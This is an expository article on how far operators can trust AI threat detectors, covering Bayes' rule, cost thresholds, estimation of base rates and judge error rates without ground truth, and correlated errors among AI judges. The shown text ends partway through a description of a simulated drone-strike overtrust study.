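# How far to trust an AI threat detector when its error rates and the frequency of threats are hidden

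## What a person must know to trust a threat detector the right amount

A threat detector labels each case it examines as a threat or not a threat, so that a person, the operator, can decide what to do about it. The case may be a suitcase on an airport belt, a connection to a company's network, a visitor walking through a gate or an aircraft on a radar screen. The detector raises an alarm if it labels the case a threat and otherwise stays silent. The operator then decides, for example, whether to search the suitcase or fire at the aircraft.

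The right amount of trust in a detector depends on how common threats are, what share of them it catches, and how often it goes off over something harmless. Operators often know none of these. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is what the operator believes about the chance that the detector's output is right, while reliance is acting on that output, whatever the operator believes.

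### Four outcomes and five rates

An alarm on a real threat is a hit, and silence on a real threat is a miss. An alarm on a harmless case is a false alarm, and silence on a harmless case is a correct rejection. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport security officer whose decision aid recognises 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags, at an airport where 1% of bags hold a threat. Over 10,000 bags, such an aid would produce on average:

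| | Bag holds a threat | Bag is harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats (here 100 in 10,000). The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm (95 of 100), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off (495 of 9,900, or 5%). The positive predictive value is the probability that a case is a threat if there is an alarm (95 of 590). The negative predictive value is the probability that a case is harmless if there is no alarm (9,405 of 9,410).

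The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, calculated down the columns of the table, are the probabilities of an alarm when a bag does and does not contain a threat. The predictive values, calculated along the rows, are the probabilities that an alarm or a clear result is correct. An officer at the belt needs the predictive values because the officer knows the detector's output but not whether the bag contains a threat. Manufacturers can measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in a laboratory by testing the machine on bags of known content, but they can't measure the predictive values there because those also depend on how common threats are at the airport.

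### What an alarm means

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, leads from the columns to the rows. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A randomly chosen bag both holds a threat and sets off an alarm with probability b × h. It is harmless and sets off an alarm anyway with probability (1 − b) × f. The positive predictive value is the first of these as a share of all alarms:

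PPV = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The same reasoning about silences gives the negative predictive value:

NPV = (1 − b) × (1 − f) / ((1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − h))

For the airport, the first formula gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. Five alarms in six are false, although the detector is right about 95% of all bags. Keeping the machine exactly as it is and changing only how many travellers carry threats gives very different answers:

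| Base rate | Probability of a threat after an alarm | Probability of a threat after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2% | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 1% | about 16% | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 10% | about 68% | about 1 in 170 |

An alarm from this detector would be right 95% of the time only if half of all bags held a threat.

When threats are rare, the false-alarm rate affects how far an alarm can be trusted much more than the hit rate does. At a base rate of 1%, raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would raise the positive predictive value from 16% to just 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. Nearly everything the detector screens is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. An operator who knows only that the detector "catches 95% of threats" therefore knows very little about how likely an alarm is to be real.

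Du and colleagues list reasons why people find this inference hard. Operators may not have the base rate and so have to guess it, or they may have it and neglect it. They may also confuse the probability of an alarm given a threat with the probability of a threat given an alarm, since both sound like a measure of how well the machine identifies threats. An officer who knows that 16 of every 100 alarms are real still doesn't know which 16, so the paper's claim that the officer need only check 16 of those bags, leaving aside the harm from mistakes, does not follow. Whether to check a bag with a 16% chance of containing a threat depends on how harmful it would be to miss a threat compared with searching a harmless bag.

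### When a small probability is enough to act on

Let p be the probability that a case is a threat, given everything the operator knows. Let C_FA be the cost of acting against a harmless case and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a real threat. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

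Researchers in computer science and medicine arrived at this rule separately. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) concludes that it can be right to act as if something were true while thinking it probably false. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are identical if H is C_FA and B is C_miss.

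At the airport with a base rate of 0.1%, an alarm means a threat about 2% of the time. Suppose that letting a weapon through is 500 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, which takes a few minutes of two people's time. The threshold for searching is then 1/501, or about 0.2%. The probability of a threat after an alarm is nearly ten times that, so the officer should search. Now suppose that a guard gets the same alarm about a person and considers shooting. If killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to stop an attacker, the threshold is 50%. If the attacker would kill ten people and the guard counts each death equally, it is 1/11, or about 9%. A 2% probability is far below both. Searching or shooting on this alarm is justified only if a miss is more than about fifty times as bad as a false alarm. It is easy to believe that missing a weapon is that much worse than a few minutes' delay,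 but very hard to believe that failing to stop an attacker is that much worse than killing an innocent person.

A search also produces information. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who can withhold treatment, test further or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without more tests above the upper one, and test in between. Opening the bag is the security officer's equivalent of a test, and at 2% it is sensible to open it if there is time.

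The threshold also determines whether the detector is worth consulting. With the search costs above, an officer at the 0.1% airport who had no detector should leave bags closed, and an alarm changes that decision. At the 10% airport, a bag that raises no alarm still has about a 0.6% chance of containing a threat, which is above the 0.2% threshold. The officer there should open every bag, so the detector doesn't affect the decision, even though it is equally accurate at both airports.

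Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A table of lending costs published with a well-known credit dataset contains this mistake. It lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. The equivalent mistake in security would be to count the officer's time when a searched bag turns out harmless but not when it turns out dangerous. C_FA and C_miss must each be the difference in cost between acting and not acting on the same case.

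### Trust, reliance and calibration

The officer who opens a bag when the alarm has a 2% chance of being right relies on the alarm while believing it is almost certainly false, so trust and reliance need separate definitions. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), the standard review of the subject, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. Other factors can stop trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

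The attitude Lee and See describe is broader than a probability, but trust in a detector can be defined more exactly. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, treats the user's view of a system as a credence, or degree of belief, and calls it calibrated when it matches the objective probability that the system is trustworthy. Trustworthiness in this sense can include fairness and transparency as well as accuracy, but for an officer looking at a flashing light, the relevant probability is just the chance that this output is right.

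The idea of calibrating trust goes back to a 1987 paper by Muir. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes Muir as saying that an operator must learn "to set his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly. Muir also advised designers to make trustworthiness easier to perceive and to help users decide which tasks to hand over, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) reports that Lee and Moray described calibration in 1994 as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capability. It also reports that Parasuraman and Riley explained in 1997 how people misuse automation by depending on it too much and disuse it by rejecting what it can do.

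Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, which may lead to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of them, which may lead to disuse. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

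Researchers usually define over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Both definitions judge a decision by its outcome, so an officer who opens a harmless bag on a detector's alert has over-relied, even though the evidence justified opening it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that current definitions of appropriate reliance lack a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It instead defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares the person's results with the payoff a rational decision-maker could expect on the same task. This comparison separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. It is a fairer test for security work because most justified searches find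 nothing.

Researchers still measure calibrated trust poorly. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they distinguish it from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with the AI. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, instead surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who considered their trust well matched to their system also reported relying on it more. But the survey didn't measure how well any of the systems worked, and Rehman notes that self-assessed calibration may differ from actual calibration. Judging calibration requires measuring both the person's trust and the system's performance, and in security the performance data is usually missing.

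### Adding the detector's evidence to one's own

So far the officer has had nothing to go on except the alarm. Most operators can also look at the X-ray image, or the person, or the radar track, and have to combine what they see with the detector's output. Bayes' rule is easiest to use for this in the form of odds, the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how much more often that evidence appears with threats than with harmless cases. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

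log odds of a threat = log odds from the base rate + log likelihood ratio of the detector's output + log likelihood ratio of the operator's own evidence

An alarm from the airport detector has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, and silence has one of 5/95, or 1/19. In natural logarithms these are about +2.9 and −2.9. A base rate of 1% gives starting odds of 1 to 99, or −4.6. Suppose the image looks suspicious to the officer, and that this impression is five times as common with threats as with harmless bags (+1.6). If the detector also raises an alarm, the three logarithms add up to just below zero, a probability of about 49%. If the image looks innocent, with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, an alarm leaves a probability of about 4%. A suspicious image and a silent detector give about 0.3%, which still exceeds the 0.2% search threshold, so the officer should open the bag. Neither the detector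 nor the officer's impression settles the decision alone, and each counts according to how well it separates threats from harmless bags.

The sum is valid only if the officer's and the detector's errors are conditionally independent, meaning that they are unrelated among bags that hold a threat and also among bags that don't. If both work from the same image and the same dense laptop battery fools both, adding the two terms counts one piece of evidence twice. An officer whose impressions only duplicate the detector's output should add nothing for them. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) assume independence in their calculations but note that people and their aids will often receive correlated information, which makes the real benefit smaller.

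Their model comes from signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions under noise. The operator sees a noisy reading that tends to be higher for threats, and responds "threat" when it exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average readings for threats and for harmless cases, in standard deviations. A rational operator with a detector uses a lower cutoff after an alarm and a higher one when there is no alarm. On the logarithmic scale, the ideal distance between these cutoffs depends only on the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, while the base rate of threats and the consequences of errors move both cutoffs together.

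Meyer and Kuchar therefore measure trust from behaviour, by dividing the distance a person puts between the two cutoffs by the ideal distance. A ratio of 1 is the warranted level of trust, a higher ratio is too much and a lower one too little. The measure distinguishes between two reasons a person might respond to too many alarms. They may be giving the detector too much weight, or they may be weighing it correctly but overestimating how common threats are.

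Even if an operator weights a detector's output perfectly, the gain may be small. When operator and detector each have a sensitivity of 1, the best possible combination reaches about 1.3. If the detector's sensitivity is 2 and the operator's is 1, the pair reaches 2.06, barely better than the detector alone. Bad weighting can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two would alone. This can happen when an operator overtrusts a poor detector or undertrusts a very good one.

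Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, observed the second of these in a laboratory. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle and a red or green light from a classification system. They learned after every trial whether they had been right. Students with sharp perception and a poor system separated their cutoffs for red and green lights by the ideal amount. Students with poor perception and a good system separated theirs by 2.0 standard deviations when 3.9 was ideal, so they gave the light about half the weight they should have. Their sensitivity with the system's help was 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better by simply obeying the light. Meyer and Kuchar find a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where people gave valid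 aids too little weight and worthless ones too much.

### Alarms and silences deserve different trust

The airport detector is right 95% of the time overall, but its alarms are right 16% of the time and its silences 99.95% of the time. An officer who trusts every output at 95% trusts alarms far too much and silences slightly too little. Measures that give trust a single value can miss this. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for monitoring trust while people use an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust and reports over-trust when the difference exceeds a set threshold. If overall accuracy were used as the estimate of trustworthiness, the difference would be zero, even though the officer's trust in each alarm would be 79 percentage points too high.

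Douer and Meyer's better classification system shows the same split in milder form. It correctly identified 87% of defective items and 87% of intact ones, and 40% of items were defective. Its red light was right 82% of the time and its green light 91%. If only 1% of items had been defective, the red light would have been right about 6% of the time. People can respond well to alarms and poorly to silence, or the reverse. Researchers in this tradition call the response to alarms compliance and the response to silence reliance, a narrower sense of the word than usual.

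A detector's silence may also deserve high trust even when the detector has very little merit. If 1% of bags contain a threat, a broken machine that never raises an alarm is right about 99% of bags. The working detector is more useful because its silence lowers the probability of a threat from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. An operator therefore has to judge both how likely an output is to be right and how far it should shift a prior opinion. The size of the shift can differ between alarms and silences. In one of Meyer and Kuchar's examples, the detector catches about 79% of threats but has a 42% false-alarm rate. Its alarm should lower the operator's cutoff by about 0.6 and its silence should raise it by 1.0, because silence from a detector that alarms so often is stronger evidence than an alarm.

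Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the separate functions of a machine, and temporally specific when it follows changes over time or between situations. Trust in a detector must be both, since the probability that an alarm is real changes whenever the base rate does. Elkan proved how to correct for this change. In terms of odds, the correction multiplies the old odds that an alarm is real by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds. Moving the detector from the 1% airport to the 10% airport multiplies the odds after an alarm by 11 and raises the probability from 16% to 68%. The rule holds only if the threats look the same as before and so do the harmless cases. A new way of hiding weapons would change the hit rate as well. Cancro and colleagues similarly note that accuracy on test data does not show whether the current case resembles that data.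 An operator needs the old rates and the new base rate to make the correction. Without any of them, the operator has to work out what can be learned from a record of alarms alone.

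## What can and cannot be learned from alarms when the truth is never shown

Suppose that colleagues in another room open the suspicious bags and never report back. The officer at the belt sees which bags set off an alarm and nothing else. After enough bags, the officer will know the alarm rate, the share of all bags that set off an alarm, very precisely. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, as before, the alarm rate is

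a = b × h + (1 − b) × f

The first term comes from threats and the second from harmless bags. The officer knows only their sum, which leaves one equation in three unknowns.

### Three detectors with the same record

Each of the detectors below raises an alarm on 10% of bags.

| Detector | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a threat after an alarm | Probability of a threat after silence |
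|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 5.8% | 45% | 0.6% |
| B | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Detectors A, B and C all go off on about one bag in ten. C does so at random, so its alarms carry no information. A and B catch the same share of threats, but threats are fifty times rarer at B's airport, and B goes off more often over harmless bags. An alarm from A is therefore fifty times as likely to be real as an alarm from B. The officer can't tell from the alarms which detector is on the belt, and watching ten million bags instead of ten thousand would only measure the alarm rate more precisely. The officer also couldn't tell why the rate had changed. If it rose to 15%, more travellers might be carrying weapons, or more might be carrying dense laptops.

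Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough observations of the available kind would determine its value. The base rate is not identifiable from alarms alone, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for large language models that answer yes-or-no questions. Whatever the base rate, any record of answers could have come from a classifier that says yes equally often for threats and harmless cases. Assuming that alarms are at least as common among threats as among harmless cases doesn't help, since they could still be equally common. The result also holds for a panel of classifiers if their errors may be related in any way. Any method that produces an interval containing the true base rate 95% of the time, whatever the truth, must give the full range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

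### What partial knowledge adds

An officer usually has some information beyond the alarms. How much it helps depends on which of the unknowns it concerns.

| What the officer learns besides the alarm rate | What follows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The hit rate and the false-alarm rate | The base rate and both predictive values | Nothing, if the two rates hold at this airport |
| The contents of every bag that set off an alarm | The positive predictive value and a minimum for the base rate | The misses, and so the hit rate and the negative predictive value |
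| The detector's response to planted threats | The hit rate and a maximum for the base rate | The false-alarm rate and the positive predictive value |
| The detector's response to bags that testers know are harmless | The false-alarm rate and, if threats are rare, roughly the positive predictive value | The hit rate and the exact base rate |
| The contents of every alarmed bag and the response to planted threats | All the rates | Nothing, if the planted threats resemble real ones |
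| The contents of a random sample of all bags | All the rates, within sampling error | Nothing, if the sample is large enough |

The entry for a known hit rate and false-alarm rate comes from rearranging the alarm-rate equation:

b = (a − f) / (h − f)

If no bag held a threat, the alarm rate would equal f, and if every bag did, it would equal h. The base rate is the observed alarm rate's distance from f, divided by the distance from f to h. For detector A this gives (10 − 5.8) / (90 − 5.8), or 5%. Rogan and Gladen set out this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the uncorrected share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. At detector B's airport, the uncorrected alarm rate would overstate the base rate a hundredfold.

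When threats are rare, the correction is accurate only if the false-alarm rate used in it is accurate. Suppose a manufacturer measures a false-alarm rate of 5.8% in the laboratory, but the rate at one airport is 9.9% because travellers there carry so many electronics. The formula then gives a base rate of 5% when the truth is 0.1%, and the officer mistakes detector B for detector A. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of such methods in medicine, Walter and Irwig (1988) note that errors in the false-positive rate usually bias the estimate more than errors in the rate of missed cases. They add that the formula can give a negative base rate, as it would here if the officer assumed a false-alarm rate of 11%.

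Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out the size of this error for AI judges that grade the work of other AI systems. In the notation used here, the estimated base rate is off by

(b × change in h + (1 − b) × change in f) / (h − f)

where the changes run from the setting in which someone measured the judge to the setting in which it works, and the denominator uses the old rates. The changes can be large. They cite an analysis of three AI judges that recognised 84 to 88% of successes when the record of the work was short, but only 18 to 48% when it was long. The analysis did not establish that length itself caused the drop.

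Knowing limits on a detector's error rates helps, though less than knowing the exact rates. If outside tests show that a detector catches at least 90% of threats and goes off on at most 8% of harmless bags, the bounds that Chen and colleagues derive put the base rate between 2.2% and 11.1% when the alarm rate is 10%. The positive predictive value could still be anything from 22% to 100%. If the limit on false alarms were 10%, the same alarm rate could occur with no threats at all.

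Officers usually open only the bags that set off alarms. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors, too, generally confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test. An officer who did this with detector A would find that 45% of alarms are real, so at least 4.5% of all bags hold a threat. If the officer also has good reason to think that no more than 10% do, the false-alarm rate must be between 5.8% and 6.1%. The hit rate, however, could be anywhere from 45% to 100%, because any threats the detector missed are in unopened bags.

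An officer who learns from planted threats that the hit rate is 90% knows that silence is fairly safe, but still knows almost nothing about alarms, because the positive predictive value could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the alarm rate is 10%, at most 11% of bags can hold a threat. The detector misses only a tenth of those, so at most 1.2% of the bags that raise no alarm hold one. Harmless test bags are more useful for judging alarms. If they set off the detector 5.8% of the time while ordinary bags do so 10% of the time, harmless bags alone can't explain the alarm rate. The positive predictive value is then about 45 to 48%, provided that no more than a tenth of bags hold threats.

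Random checks require the fewest assumptions. Opening 1,000 randomly chosen bags that raised no alarm would reveal about six threats with detector A, probably none with B and about fifty with C.

### Using other judges in place of the truth

The officer can also look at the X-ray image, and may hope that a second opinion will do instead of the truth. With two judges there are four combinations of verdicts (both say threat, only the officer does, only the detector does, neither does). Their shares add up to 100%, so the record contains three independent proportions. The unknowns are the base rate, two hit rates and two false-alarm rates. Three equations cannot fix five unknowns. Walter and Irwig set out the same count for other arrangements:

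| Arrangement | Observed proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one setting | 1 | 3 |
| Two judges, one setting | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two settings | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one setting | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one setting | 15 | 9 |

The two-setting solution comes from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). People from two populations with different base rates of a disease each take the same two tests. The second population adds three observed proportions but only one unknown, its base rate, as long as each test has the same error rates in both populations. If the base rates were equal, the second population would add no new information. The method also requires the two tests' errors to be independent, given whether a person has the disease.

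Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. Without knowing who was ill, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only missed cases, not false positives. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own two tests both rely on a reaction in the skin of the arm.

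Even when there are enough equations to solve for the unknowns, two solutions fit the data equally well. The tuberculosis data are just as consistent with a school district where 97% of people are ill and the tests come out positive for nearly all the healthy and almost none of the sick. Analysts can rule out this second solution only by assuming beforehand that a test is better than chance, and that assumption can be wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fitted a model, without using the correct answers, to 42 settings in which language models had judged responses. In the 35 settings where the judge accepted correct responses more often than incorrect ones, a random correct response ranked above a random incorrect one 81% of the time. In the other seven, the figure was 37%, which is worse than chance.

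With three judges, a single setting is enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general procedure for estimating each judge's error rates when a patient's true condition is unknown. The procedure starts with a guess about every case, such as the majority verdict, and calculates the judges' error rates as if the guesses were correct. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

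For yes-or-no verdicts there is also a direct formula, which shows why three judges succeed where two fail. Let g be a judge's hit rate minus the judge's false-alarm rate. If errors are conditionally independent, two judges agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. The covariance of their verdicts, a measure of that extra agreement, is

C₁₂ = b × (1 − b) × g₁ × g₂

One covariance can't separate the base rate from the two judges' skill. Three judges give three covariances and also a three-way term T, the average product of the judges' deviations from their own alarm rates, which equals b(1 − b)(1 − 2b) × g₁ × g₂ × g₃. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) combines them so that the judges' skill cancels:

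T² / (C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃) = (1 − 2b)² / (b × (1 − b))

The left side of the equation can be calculated from the record, and the only unknown on the right is the base rate. The equation can be tested on data from Walter and Irwig, in which three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lung. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed on the rest. The left side comes to 15.4, which gives a base rate of 5.4%, the same as Walter and Irwig's estimate. They also estimated that the first and third readers each missed about a quarter of cases and the second reader more than a third.

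### When the judges make the same mistakes

Walter and Irwig were not sure that the second reader was the worst, because the same verdicts could have arisen if the other two tended to make the same mistakes. The calculation treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of judges who share errors and underestimates that of a judge who errs independently.

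Suppose an officer and two detectors all respond only to dense laptop batteries. They would agree on every bag, just as three perfect judges of weapons would, so the three-judge formula would give each of them an error rate of zero. Its estimate of how common weapons are would actually be the share of bags that contain a dense battery. A fourth judge allows a partial check, because there are then fifteen proportions from which to estimate nine unknowns, and the extra proportions can reveal a bad fit. But Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss real dependence between judges, and that a bad fit can have other causes.

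Conditional independence is hardest to defend when a human and a machine examine the same image, because a weapon lying edge-on is hard for both to see. Adding more AI systems may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on about 1,000 items and found it about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Chen and colleagues expect language models to make the same errors because they share training data and are trained in similar ways, and for that reason they reject Dawid and Skene's approach for these models.

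Shared evidence also affects how an officer should combine a detector's output with their own impression. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the evidence about a case as a set of cues, some available only to the human, some only to the AI and some to both. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. A person who treats the AI's advice as entirely new evidence counts the shared cues twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect.

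In the model, someone who doesn't discount the cues they share with the AI and gives it full weight can be less accurate than they would be alone. This happens when the overlap is above one half and the AI has relatively little evidence of its own. With an overlap of 90%, the AI lowers accuracy if it has less than 80% as much evidence as the person. For example, a person who is right 76% of the time alone is right about 75% of the time with an AI that has 40% as much evidence. The loss is small, but properly discounting the shared cues would have prevented it. Giving the AI too little weight can also reduce the loss, so full trust is not the most accurate policy in this situation.

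Kong and colleagues then applied the model to people answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, but people gave its advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This was a bigger problem than double counting, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The overlap was also low, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, though it reached 20% in mathematics. An officer and a detector examining the same X-ray image probably share far more than that. But the researchers needed the correct answers to measure the overlap, and the officer doesn't have them.

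The same difficulty arises with three judges. Ameur and colleagues simulated a panel with shared errors and a true base rate of 52.5%. Assuming that the judges erred independently gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the simulated amount of dependence gave a range from 41% to 60%. That amount cannot be estimated from the judges' verdicts alone. In a further simulation, the average error of the estimate made without true answers grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence increased. When humans established the truth for a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed at or below one point. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random checks by default, with the panel's verdicts as a supplement.

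### Acting on a prior

A Bayesian, someone who expresses every uncertainty as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, could object that an officer doesn't need to identify the unknown rates. The officer can assign probabilities to their possible values (a prior), average over them, and take the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the officer knows that the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Averaged over the two possibilities, 9.5% of bags set off an alarm, and 4.8% both set off an alarm and hold a threat. The officer should therefore put the chance that the first alarm is for a real threat at about 50%. That estimate is correct given what the officer believes, but the true figure, as before, is about 2% at an airport with the lower base rate and 68% at one with the higher.

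In this example the mismatch is temporary. The alarm rate would be 5.1% at one airport and 14% at the other, so an officer can soon use the record to tell them apart. Five alarms in the first hundred bags would make the lower base rate about 74 times as likely as the higher one. The Bayesian is right that an officer who knows the detector's error rates can start from a rough prior and correct it with experience.

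Seeing more alarms won't help an officer work out whether detector A, B or C is on the belt, because all three predict alarms on 10% of bags. An officer who considers them equally likely should give the first alarm a 17% probability of being a real threat, the average of 45%, 0.9% and 5%, and should give the millionth alarm the same probability. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, explains that the data provide information about only some combinations of the unknowns. For the others, the prior stays the same however much data arrives. One of Gustafson's examples is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 52 positive results, 699 negative and 36 missing. If the reasons for the missing results might be related to infection, the survey data can't show how many of the 36 were infected, and surveying more people in the same way would not help.

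Whether this matters depends on the decision. An officer who should search any bag with more than a 0.2% chance of holding a threat should search after an alarm from A, B or C, since even B's alarms are right 0.9% of the time. The guard from the previous section should shoot if the probability of an attack exceeds 9%. If the guard gives the three detectors equal prior probabilities, the probability of an attack after an alarm is 17%, and the guard should shoot. A second guard with the same threshold, who gives detector A a prior probability of 10% and each of the others 45%, puts it at 7% and should not shoot. Both reason correctly, and their estimates would not get closer however long they watched the same alarms.

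Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove the stronger result that two Bayesians can stay far apart forever even though they watch the same endless series of signals and come to agree on how often each signal occurs. Some forms of doubt about how the signals relate to the truth can cause this, even when the doubt is tiny. Each Bayesian may be nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not. The paper also shows that more alarms need not mean more danger. For example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest faulty instruments.

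As Bayesians say, each guard still has a best action given their prior, and someone who has to act may have nothing better to go on. But calibrated trust has to match how often the detector is actually right, and neither guard can find that out by reasoning or by watching. A trust level of 17% would be calibrated on average across many sites if each detector were used at a third of them. Knowing those proportions would require someone to have found out the truth at some of those sites.

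Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which later writers usually call ambiguity. An officer who knows all the rates and wonders about one bag faces risk, while an officer who cannot tell A from B faces ambiguity. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat the two differently. When offered a bet on the colour of a ball, they prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices.

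This dislike of ambiguity may not make operators wary of a detector with unknown error rates. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people showed the aversion when they compared a vague bet with a clear one, but it seemed to disappear when they judged the vague bet alone. Most operators have only one detector and no well-understood one to compare it with.

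## A drone-strike simulation with random AI advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in much the same position as an officer who can't tell detector A from detector C. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone, and a robot advised them on whether the people on the ground were enemies. They didn't know how accurate the robot was and never found out whether a strike had hit enemies or civilians. The robot's advice was random, but participants followed it most of the time when it contradicted them. The researchers concluded that people are strongly disposed to overtrust AI.

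Each participant visited 12 destinations. At each one, eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 650 milliseconds each, four with a checkmark for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant identified it from memory as "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). After the robot gave its opinion, the participant answered and rated their confidence again. The robot then commented a second time, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

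The robot agreed with the participant's first judgment on half of the trials and disagreed on the other half, in a fixed order unrelated to the right answer. Participants had reason to expect better advice. The robot said it was programmed to process this sort of image but could make mistakes, and it left the final decision to them. It also turned towards the pictures as if watching them, and it agreed with the participant on the practice trial.

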